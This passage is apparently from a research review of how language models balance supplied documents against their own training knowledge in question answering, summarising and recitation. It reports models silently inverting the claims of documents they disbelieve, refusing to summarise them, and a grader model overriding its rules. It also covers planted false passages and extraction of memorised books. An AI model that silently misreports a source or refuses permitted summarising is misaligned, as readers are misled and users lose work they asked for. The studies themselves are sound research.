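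In the memory-only task, the prompt tells the model to "ignore everything given to you" and to answer from its own belief. The questions were chosen because the model had a stable answer to them. GPT-5.2 picked its own belief from four options 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it. When a plausible passage contradicted it, the figure was 33.7%, which is a severe failure to follow the instruction for a strong model. With an implausible passage, the figure was 71.8%.

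The two instructions can be compared directly on the open models. Each score is the percentage of correct choices when the passage contradicts the model's own belief. The correct choice is the passage's answer in the passage-only task and the model's belief in the memory-only task.

| Model | Passage only, plausible | Memory only, plausible | Passage only, implausible | Memory only, implausible |
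|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 18.4 | 38.2 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 25.7 | 41.6 | 48.4 |

With plausible passages, three of the five models did better when told to use only the passage than when told to use memory. Qwen2.5-7B did about equally well in both tasks. OLMo2-13B did better when told to use memory, but it scored only 25.9% in the passage-only task even when the passage agreed with its memory, so conflict between the two is not its main difficulty in that task. With implausible passages, four of the five models did better when told to use memory.

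So models don't always obey "use only the text" better than "ignore the text". When told to use memory, all five models kept to their own beliefs more often if the passage was absurd than if it was believable. When told to use only the passage, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B followed absurd passages more often than believable ones, and the other three models followed them less often. The one-sentence falsehoods in Jeripity Venkata's test were mostly believable, which makes an instruction to use memory harder to follow.

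### Better arguments in the text strengthen the wrong mode too

*Task Matters* next added explanations to the plausible contradicting passages, supporting the passage's answer over the model's own. The longer version of the Kodimunai text describes rising education and easier access to cities, which supposedly moved people out of fishing. The explanations raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2% to 85.5% in the passage-only task and lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% in the memory-only task. Mistral-7B's score rose from 28.5% to 42.2% in the passage-only task and fell from 18.4% to 6.4% in the memory-only task.

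An explanation makes the text more persuasive without changing the requested mode, so it helps when the text is the right source and hurts when it is not. We would expect this from the mixture formula, in which the instruction is one piece of evidence among several and other features of the prompt can outweigh it. Length alone is not the cause. When the researchers repeated the original passage until it was as long as the explained version, models again did better in the passage-only task, but their performance fell much less in the memory-only task.

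Stating the instruction more forcefully did not reliably help. The researchers compared "Try to answer based on ..." with a neutral wording and with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use ...". Mistral-7B's average score rose from 45.7% with the weakest wording to 49.5% with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2% to 30.8%. They report that scores with agreeing and contradicting passages followed the same relative pattern under all three wordings. Their detailed figures for Mistral-7B do not fully support this, because in the passage-only task the model scored higher with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones, the reverse of the main experiment.

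Models are often used to grade other models' answers. In one test, the grading prompt told GPT-4o not to check facts and to treat the reference answer as correct. One question asked whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer being graded also said yes, then repeated a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the grading rules allowed false details around a correct main answer. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, but it shows a model breaking an instruction to rely only on the supplied text, for reasons that many users would welcome.

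### Asking for a check while naming a winner

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found that asking a model to check a supplied text before answering, as a guard against false documents, can make matters worse, depending on which source the same prompt puts first. They used 3,629 questions about dated news events, 1,827 from before the models' training data ended and 1,802 from after. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one passage with the true answer, one with a planted false answer and one with no answer.

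The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they disagreed, to give the answer it believed correct. A prompt called Verify told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if it was not. Otherwise, the model was to base its answer mainly on the passage and use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

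On the earlier events, all five models tested adopted more false answers with Verify. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. The other three already adopted about 80% with the baseline prompt, and their rates rose by six to ten points. In one example, o4-mini was given a false passage but correctly said with the baseline prompt that Joe Biden had nominated Xavier Becerra as health secretary in December 2020. With Verify, it gave the name planted in the passage, Julian Castro. Questions that the model had answered correctly with the baseline prompt accounted for 92% of GPT-5.1's new errors and 72% of o4-mini's.

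Verify also made models worse at using true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with a true passage fell from 92.3% to 62.5% and o4-mini's from 85.8% to 64.2%, almost entirely because the models abstained. On 186 questions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly with both the true and the false passage under the baseline prompt, but under Verify it gave the planted answer when the passage was false and abstained when it was true. Any check the model performed therefore did not separate true passages from false ones.

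Part of the rise in false answers comes from models following the instruction. Lai and Huang always count the true answer as correct, but a model told to make the passage its primary basis has good reason to report what the passage contains. In this report's terms, Verify is a request for both grounding and truth, and a model cannot provide both when the passage is false. This conflict does not explain the abstentions on true passages.

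To separate the effect of asking for a check from the effect of naming a preferred source, Lai and Huang tested more prompts on 902 questions about the most recent events. One prompt, Passage-first, told the model to prefer the passage in a conflict but didn't ask for a check. The rate of false answers rose above the baseline in all five models, from 82.3% to 97.3% for o4-mini. The rate was lower with Verify than with Passage-first in all five, by 17.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick but by only 1.8 for o4-mini. This suggests that telling models to prefer the passage caused the increase and that asking for a check partly offset it. Lai and Huang acknowledge that the prompts also differ in other wording, so the estimates of the two effects are approximate.

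Without a passage, the models could answer only 1% to 10% of the questions about recent events, so the high rates on these questions do not by themselves show disobedience. Where Verify reduced false answers on these events, the models mostly abstained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer in 247 replies, declining to answer in 243 and answering correctly in four.

The prompt that worked best on the earlier events reversed the priority by warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and telling the model that its own knowledge took precedence. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that Verify had displaced for GPT-5.1 and 611 of 707 for o4-mini, with a range of 82.5% to 98.9% across the five models. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline, so the warning did not make models reject good evidence on these events. On the recent events,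 where o4-mini had less knowledge of its own, the same prompt lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

Even with the warning, the models still adopted some false answers from passages on questions they had answered correctly without one. Lai and Huang report that, on these questions, the warning cut GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 33.1% to 12.9%, while DeepSeek V3 still adopted 29.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 53.5%. Because the models could answer these questions and the prompt included an instruction to trust that knowledge, neither ignorance nor a vague instruction explains the remaining errors.

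### Why setting a text aside is harder

One explanation is that answering from a supplied text is easier because the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. To answer from memory, it must retrieve the answer while the prompt contains a competing one, and experiments on internal states suggest that models handle copying and recall differently. Plausible text makes the competing answer stronger, which fits GPT-5.2's collapse in the memory-only task and its partial recovery when the text was absurd.

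Training may be another explanation. Developers want models to accept corrections and use the documents people give them, so a habit of deferring to the prompt is useful in most conversations. Gemini's results suggest such a habit, because it could resist the text but rarely did so unless asked. It followed the false sentence 96% of the time even after giving its own answer, but adopted the planted answer only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. None of these experiments varied the training, so they cannot show how much of the difference training causes.

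Whatever the cause, leaving the document out is a more reliable way to get recall than asking the model to ignore it. This is not always possible, because some users need both sources, as the reader with the opinion piece did, and search systems insert documents that the user did not choose.

### Planted sentences and ordinary documents

The passages in these experiments are short, answer the question directly, and usually come with no author or publisher. This makes it easy to see which source a model used, but it also makes the experiments unlike daily use. Real users can see whether a claim comes from a government office or an anonymous forum, and models often receive the same information. Neither Jeripity Venkata nor Lai and Huang gave the models such details, so their results do not show how naming a passage's author or publisher would change how much a model relies on it.

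It is also unclear whether the laboratory results overstate or understate how much a document influences a model. An ordinary document can have more influence than a planted sentence because it is longer and supports its claims, or less because it mixes the relevant claim with others or never states it outright. Jeripity Venkata concedes that results from artificial conflicts do not reliably carry over to working search systems, and Augenstein's warning that such conflicts are rare in retrieved documents also applies here.

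Grading is easier in these experiments than in most real work. The answer to a question about a director is a single name, so a program or another model can decide which source it matches. A summary of a long report contains dozens of claims, and a model can silently replace one that conflicts with what it learned in training while reproducing the rest. In *FutureBench*, the same model wrote the passages and graded the replies. A second model agreed with 92% of its grades in a balanced sample, but no human checked them.

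## Experiments on summarising documents the model disbelieves

A request for a summary already tells the model to keep to the supplied text. The reader wants to know what the document claims, so a good summary of a false document repeats its false claims. Models often fail to do this when they "disbelieve" a document, meaning only that it contradicts what they learned in training.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* by Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) provides the most detailed evidence and introduced a set of test documents called FaithConflict. It found a large effect and attributes much of it to post-training. The evidence is better for the effect than for that explanation, and the scoring counts some honest summaries as failures.

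### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Each FaithConflict document comes from a template of about 264 words that reads like an announcement by a large research collaboration and repeats a claim in three places. For each pair of documents, the team inserted a claim that models should accept (such as that the Earth orbits the Sun) in one and a claim that they should reject (that the Sun orbits the Earth) in the other, and kept the rest of the text the same. This produced 940 pairs, or 1,880 documents.

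The claims fall into three groups. In 386 pairs, which the team calls the safety documents, the opposed claim is false health advice, a denial of established science or a social stereotype. Another 248 pairs contain harmless errors of fact or mathematics. The remaining 306 concern contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a proper scientific hypothesis. These serve as a control because models should have no firm answer to them. The documents in a pair can differ in more than truth. One pair contrasts a statement that race does not determine character with an insult about Black people, so the second document is offensive as well as false.

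The team tested 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from eight model families. Some were saved partway through post-training. Each checkpoint wrote a one-sentence summary of every document. A separate model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then compared each summary with its source and labelled it as faithful or as one of six kinds of failure.

The main measure, the FaithGap, is the share of faithful summaries when the claim is agreeable minus the share when it is opposed. The subtraction removes mistakes that a model makes equally often on both kinds of document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposed ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, Claude was faithful only to the agreeable version in 311 and only to the opposed version in 7, which gives the same gap.

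### From hedging to silent inversion

Suppose a document announces that a large study has confirmed that penguins can fly. The table gives an invented summary for each label.

| Label | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that penguins can fly. | Faithful |
| Open disclaimer | A large study confirmed that penguins can fly. [Note: this contradicts established zoology.] | Faithful |
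| Hedging | A large study claims that penguins can fly. | Failure |
| Editorial label | A large study falsely concluded that penguins can fly. | Failure |
| Appended correction | A large study confirmed that penguins can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. | Failure |
| Reframing | This is a parody of a scientific announcement about penguins. | Failure |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | Failure |
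| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that penguins cannot fly. | Failure |

If a model refuses to summarise a document, the reader can see the refusal and go to the source. It is much worse for the model to reverse the document's conclusion without saying so, because the reader comes away believing that the document supports the opposite of what it says. GPT-4o did this with a document claiming that same-sex parents cause psychological damage to their children, which it summarised as a study that had found no evidence of harm.

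The gap counts all six failures equally, which hides large differences between models. The next table gives the percentages for how three models summarised the opposed safety documents.

| Model | Faithful or open disclaimer | Refusal | Silent inversion | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B after preference training | 36.3 | 0.0 | 46.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
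| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 46.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 |

Claude had the widest overall gap of the 22 checkpoints on this prompt, but it mostly refused and almost never inverted a safety document. Tulu-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a slightly smaller gap and inverted nearly half of these documents. The paper's subtitle, about models that "silently override" their task, fits Tulu-3 far better than Claude.

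### Size and firm beliefs

Every checkpoint had a positive gap on the plain summary prompt. The smallest, 3.8 points, was for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 that had received only imitation training, without safety examples. In all five open families, the larger finished model had a wider gap than the smaller one. The difference was large for Llama-3.1 (7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion) and small for Gemma-3 (10.7 at 12 billion and 13.5 at 27 billion).

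Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful, but size alone doesn't produce the effect. After imitation training only, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 had a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 6.3 for the 8-billion version. DeepSeek-V3, far larger than either, had a gap of 15.8.

The gap clearly depended on the kind of claim. It averaged 30.7 points on safety documents, 16.8 on harmless errors and −0.4 on contested questions, where every model's gap was between −3.9 and 2.6. The team takes this to mean that models depart from a source only if they firmly believe it is wrong. This is plausible, but the team assigned beliefs by category and describes no test of what each model believed. *Task Matters*, by contrast, built its questions from each model's own consistent answers. The contested group also includes the claim that the Armenian genocide is a disputed story exaggerated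 for political purposes, which most current models would presumably reject.

A gap near zero also does not mean that models summarise contested subjects well in general. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems built on language models tend to smooth over disagreement between sources and give the majority opinion too much weight. FaithConflict does not test for this, because each document makes one claim and contains no minority view for the summary to omit.

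### Reasoning before summarising

Prompting models to reason step by step about what the document claims before summarising it widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints, though one might expect this to make summaries more faithful. The gap rose from 26.1 points to 40.7 for Llama-3.1 70B and from 15.8 to 24.7 for DeepSeek-V3. It fell from 31.4 to 26.5 for the finished Tulu-3 70B, so the increase was not universal among large models.

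Claude's gap stayed at about 32 points only because it became unreliable on both kinds of document, faithfully summarising 42.4% of the agreeable ones and 10.3% of the opposed ones. Its reasoning usually included an argument that the document was fabricated or was misinformation. Researchers had in fact fabricated the documents for the test, but the task was still to report the claim. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning covered the document's structure but left out that the summary would change the claim.

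Step-by-step reasoning can also improve summaries. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025), models reasoned about types of factual error while comparing a finished news summary with its source, and they corrected many of the errors. The difference may come from what the models reason about. Comparing two texts directs a model's attention to mismatches between them, while reasoning about a false claim can lead it to judge whether the claim is true.

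### Which stage of training widens the gap

The team could measure the gap after each stage of post-training for four models. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
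|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

During preference training, the gap at least doubled in three of the four models and almost exactly doubled in the fourth. It changed little afterwards. Tulu-3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of the opposed safety documents before preference training and 46.9% after it. Hedging also rose slightly there, from 2.3% to 4.9%, so Zahraei and colleagues' own figures don't support their suggestion that preference training removes the hedges that would have made the change visible.

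To measure what each stage contributes, they trained their own models from Llama-3.1 8B with the Tulu 3 data. The gap was 9.7 points after imitation training and grew by another 12.1, to 21.8, after preference training. Imitation training therefore produced 44% of the final gap in this run, a much more even split than the jump in Tulu-3 70B suggests.

They then repeated both stages without the examples that a classifier had marked as showing safety behaviour, such as refusals and warnings. The final gap barely moved, from 21.8 points to 20.2. On safety documents it fell from 40.4 to 32.9, and on harmless errors it rose from 20.8 to 25.0. Removing the safety examples therefore eliminated less than a fifth of the gap on safety documents, although the team calls safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on them. The classifier may have missed some examples. Ordinary training towards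 correct answers may also teach a model to correct whatever it reads, which would explain why a gap appears for mathematics too.

### Whether the preference data explain the effect

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the effect arises because the preference data mark faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the rejected answer, but they do not show that the data contain such pairs. Their closest test used a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) released with Tulu 3. They gave it a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document, both written from fixed templates. It scored the faithful one higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety documents, but in 50% on health misinformation and only 23.1% on simple factual falsehoods.

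The reward model therefore scored faithful reports higher overall, though less consistently on safety documents, and it scored corrections clearly higher on plain facts. When the team scored real model outputs instead of templates, unfaithful answers on safety documents scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Corrections may score well simply because they are fluent.

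Changing the preference data did reduce the gap. The team repeated the preference stage for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposed document. The gap fell to 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released model under the same conditions. This doesn't show that the original pairs caused the gap, and the team did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

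### A stricter instruction

The team also tested a stronger mode signal on 15 checkpoints, a prompt instructing the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of its own. The share of opposed documents summarised faithfully rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, so the instruction eliminated most of these two models' unfaithful summaries. Claude improved less, from 66.7% to 75.5%. Its share rose from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics, but only from 25.2% to 39.7% on social stereotypes.

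Four checkpoints got worse, and Gemma-3 12B lost the most. Its share of faithful summaries on social stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. Zahraei and colleagues explain that Gemma had often repeated the claim and added an open disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade. This can explain only part of the drop, because a summary that merely lost its disclaimer would still have been faithful, so Gemma must also have changed the summaries themselves.

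### The judge, the templates and real posts

All these figures depend on Qwen's labels. Five people labelled 100 summaries by the same rules, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful always matched Qwen's. Lee and colleagues also found that model judgements of news summaries correlate strongly with human ones. So Qwen probably applied the rules correctly, but the rules are questionable.

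The rules count "according to the document" as hedging, although this is a normal way to report a source. A correction that begins with "However" fails, while the same correction in a separate note passes. The rules' example of an open disclaimer is a summary that uses the word "claims", which they treat elsewhere as a hedge. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge summaries, accepted paraphrase and considered only factual content, a rule that would probably let some of the hedges pass. Counting hedges as failures makes little difference in the main experiment. GPT-4o failed on 21.4% of opposed documents, with hedging accounting for 6.0 percentage points. After preference training, Tulu-3 70B failed on 34.5%, with hedging accounting for 3.6 points.

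The one test on real texts used 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Under the plain prompt, seven models misreported between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly by hedging. Silent inversion occurred in only two of 4,592 responses. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average failure rate from 40.9% to 30.5%, whereas it usually raised the rate on the templates. The team treats these rates as a lower bound on how often models override a source they disagree with. But the test included no matching true posts, and a model might write "the author claims" about any Reddit post, so the rates could equally be too high.

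The silent inversions may therefore depend on the templates, in which a large collaboration announces an absurd result with complete confidence. They do not depend on the request for a summary, because when the team asked questions about the same documents and told the models to answer only from the text, the open models' average gap on safety documents was still 30.6 points. When the team asked for the conclusion in the document's own words, Llama-3.1 70B's overall gap shrank to 2.5 points but Claude's grew to 45.4. Nobody has yet run the test on translation, conversation or several documents at once.

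No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The team tried to include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but left them out because they returned empty or unusable outputs, so it is unclear whether the strongest current models behave the same way.

### Correcting a source silently or openly

There is a good argument for departing from a harmful source. One FaithConflict document recommends that babies sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. A model gets full marks for reporting this without comment as the finding of a large study, even though a parent who reads only the summary would get dangerous advice.

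Zahraei and colleagues agree that a model should intervene when somebody asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. They object to changing a source without telling the reader, but they count an open disclaimer as faithful. That removes most of the reason to depart from the source, because a disclaimer warns the parent and still lets a researcher who is cataloguing bad health advice learn what the document recommends. Some material is too dangerous to repeat at all, but the model can openly refuse to summarise it, although the FaithGap counts a refusal as a failure.

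Silent correction also relies on the model being right, whereas a reader can at least check a visible correction. In *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), a Llama model without access to outside evidence recognised 53% of false headlines and 69% of true ones. A summariser with that judgement would wrongly correct almost a third of the true headlines. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that models often accept plausible falsehoods and miss risky ones such as financial scams.

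Some developers nevertheless design systems to make corrections silently. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains a safety layer with a prompt to rewrite harmful replies without explanation. The layer works on replies rather than sources, but it could also rewrite a summary of a harmful document. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a news summary to agree with both the article and outside evidence. If the article is wrong, no plain summary can agree with both, so the reader needs to know which one the system followed.

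An open disclaimer would satisfy both sides, but models rarely add one without being asked. Under the plain prompt, Gemma-3 27B had the highest rate of any checkpoint, adding a disclaimer for 10% of the opposed documents, compared with 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.2% for GPT-4o.

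## Measurements of recitation from training text

When a model recites a text, it has no source in the prompt to work from, as it does when it summarizes. Researchers have measured whether models can reproduce a text when the user wants it, and whether they avoid copying when the user wants something new. Large models reproduce a few famous texts almost perfectly and most others hardly at all. In everyday writing, they copy many short passages from their training text and occasionally a very long one.

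Most of this research grew out of worries about copyright and privacy, so it treats copying as a fault. Few studies check whether a requested recitation is accurate.

### Three measures of copying

The simplest measure is the length of the longest run of characters, words or tokens that an output shares with a known text. Another is the share of the output that occurs in a large collection of texts. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) define the *overlap rate* as the share of the output's characters that belong to a matching stretch of at least 50 characters. The QUIP-Score, which *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses, is the share of all runs of 25 consecutive characters in the output that occur in the collection.

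Percentages from different measures are not comparable. Suppose a model copies a 100-character sentence but gets the 60th character wrong, and no run of 25 characters that includes the error occurs in the collection. The longest match is the first 59 characters. The 40 characters after the error are too few to count, so the overlap rate is 59%. The sentence contains 76 runs of 25 characters, and 25 of them include the error, so the QUIP-Score is 51/76, or 67%. A second error at the 30th character would cut the longest match to 40 characters, the overlap rate to zero and the QUIP-Score to 34%.

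A third measure uses the model's probabilities instead of its output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and multiplied together the probabilities of the next 50. If every correct token has a probability of 90%, the model produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the product is at least 0.1%. That is good evidence that the weights store the passage, but a user might have to prompt the model a thousand times to get it.

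### Stock phrases and predictable text

A match does not prove recitation. The 50-character matches that Aerni and colleagues found included a phrase about the frequency of microwaves that occurs on only a handful of web pages, but also "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write.

Longer matches are better evidence of recitation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that sentences absent from a model's training data still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with that data on average, and 49 at most. They also cite a result from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) about OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens about a quarter as often for unseen texts as for training texts. For 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.02% of unseen texts and 0.74%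 of training texts.

Even a long match can be the completion of a predictable pattern, which Prashanth and colleagues call reconstruction. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists texts that a model completed exactly although researchers had filtered them out of its training data. They include the alphabet and a calendar that runs from one weekday to the next.

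Cooper and colleagues checked for such false alarms by testing Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

### Reciting a known book

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models that continue a text and have not been trained as chatbots. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of books in its training data, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter*. It generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel from a few opening words.

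Models of similar size differ greatly in how much of a famous book they memorise, so fame alone doesn't determine what a model can recite. Memorised passages covered about 49% of *The Alchemist* for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Coverage also depends on the length of the excerpt in the prompt. Llama's memorised passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800. The mixture formula would predict this increase, because a longer excerpt gives the model more evidence of which text it is continuing. But a longer excerpt can't supply text that the weights don't hold, and for some books the extra context helped very little.

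Commercial chatbots can also store nearly all of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to extract a famous novel from four such models in 2025. The amount they recovered ranged from part of one chapter to nearly the whole novel, depending on the model. Most of their attempts on other books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

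### Where recitation turns into invention

*GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) is one of the few papers to treat exact recitation as something users want. Iranians often quote the medieval poets Hafez and Saadi in conversation and expect the listener to complete the couplet. The researchers gave each model the poet's name and one line, and asked for the next. They ran the same test on Shakespeare's sonnets. The table gives the percentage of lines that each model reproduced exactly or with at most a fifth of the characters wrong. A dash means they did not test the model on that poet.

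| Model | Shakespeare | Hafez | Saadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 3.6 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 0.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 0.2 | – |

GPT-5.2's lower score on Saadi than on Hafez is surprising because both are famous poets who wrote in Persian. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suggest that some poems occur more often in the training data, but outsiders cannot check this because the developers do not publish the data.

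When the models failed, they commonly made up a continuation, paraphrased the line in prose or gave a line from another poem. A made-up line in the right style looks like a successful recitation to a reader who doesn't know the poem. The request was the same each time, so the task mode had not changed, and the models kept writing after they ran out of stored text.

The models could often recognise lines that they could not produce. GPT-5.2 picked Saadi's next line from three candidates 85.5% of the time. This does not prove that it had stored the line, because meaning and style can also indicate the right answer.

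Training a model as a chatbot may make recitation harder. Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of the Shakespeare lines before this training and 4.6% after it, and Qwen2.5 7B's rate fell from 8.3% to 2.0%. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh call the result preliminary because the two versions of each model also received different prompts.

Models show a similar shift from recall to invention with stories. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) scored stories that three models wrote in Urdu on how well their plot, theme and resolution matched the originals, rather than on exact wording. All three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare". For less familiar sources they kept only the theme, and for classic Urdu stories they made up a plot based on the words in the title.

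### Copying in ordinary writing

Aerni and colleagues measured how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them. They gave 2024 chatbots everyday requests, such as a tutorial, a film review or a short story, and searched for the output in 10 terabytes of web text. The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. These rates include stock phrases, but they are lower bounds on copying from the web because the models had probably also trained on pages outside the collection.

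Overlap with the web depended heavily on the kind of request. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing. Encyclopaedia articles averaged more than 27% overlap, whereas half of the stories written for an online fiction forum's prompts contained no 50-character match. This is partly because there are fewer ways to explain how to set up a web server than to tell a story. Memory also contributes, since news articles about events before the end of training had almost twice the overlap rate of articles about later events.

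The models copy less when asked to invent. This is only a modest success, because the measures detect shared wording and would miss a borrowed plot or similarities among many generated stories. People asked for the same kinds of writing copied less than the models did. The median human text had no 50-character match, although the average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

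About 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and 0.01% contained a match of 1,000. Most of the longest matches contained computer code. Temperature had a negligible effect on copying, which is more evidence against using it to signal the mode.

Barmina and colleagues improved on this method by using three open models whose complete training data they could search. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with any training document. Between 0.4% and 0.9% of outputs did so when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and between 9.0% and 13.6% did when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, and most of the long matches were licences, code and other boilerplate.

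These results show how much the input determines whether a model recites. A model can also recite the wrong text. Given the opening of a training document, the models produced its true next 50 tokens only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time, so most of the long matches came from other documents. All three were base models, without post-training, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the rates to chatbots.

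### Telling a model not to copy

Telling a model not to copy reduces copying but does not eliminate it. When Aerni and colleagues added such an instruction, the average overlap rate fell from about 16% to 6% for the Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Some outputs still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters.

The instruction can also suppress copying that the user asked for. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) told Tulu-3 8B not to reproduce its training data. In stories, poems and speeches, the share of 11-word sequences that occurred in a large training corpus fell only from 8.7% to 8.4%. But the share of famous passages that the model could quote on request fell from 28.0% to 17.3%. A request for a quotation is plainly a request to copy, but a model writing a story may have no indication that its next sentence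 is already in its training data.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of memorised passages and paraphrases. Training favoured the original when the prompt contained "Copying: Yes" and the paraphrase when it contained "Copying: No". Afterwards, the model quoted 27.5% of the famous passages under "Yes" and 10.5% under "No", and the overlap in creative writing was 8.6% under "Yes" and 6.3% under "No". The trained signal reduced unwanted copying more than the plain instruction had, and users could still choose "Yes" when they wanted a quotation. However, the model's score on a general test of following instructions fell from 32.8 to 23.9 under "No".

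### Proverbs with a new ending

MemoTrap, the proverb test from the decoding experiments, sets an instruction against a memorised phrase. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models can do worse than smaller ones, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and beginning "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", not the memorised "fonder". The test isolates this conflict unusually well. The instruction names the required word and no fact is in dispute, so a failure cannot come from missing knowledge.

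*Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) reports a score of 68.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, far above LLaMA 30B's 25.8% with ordinary decoding. Both models date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Inverse Scaling* acknowledges a loophole in the test. A model that starts with "fonder" might go on to write "fonder, but the suitcase heavy", which would satisfy the request.

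*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test using riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The altered version changes the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that simple counting gives the answer. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Most of the errors on altered riddles came from treating them as trick questions.

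The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that memory caused some of the errors. It is weaker evidence than MemoTrap's that models disobey instructions, because the researchers didn't tell the models that the riddles had changed. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the changes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still avoided the trick answer on most of the altered riddles.

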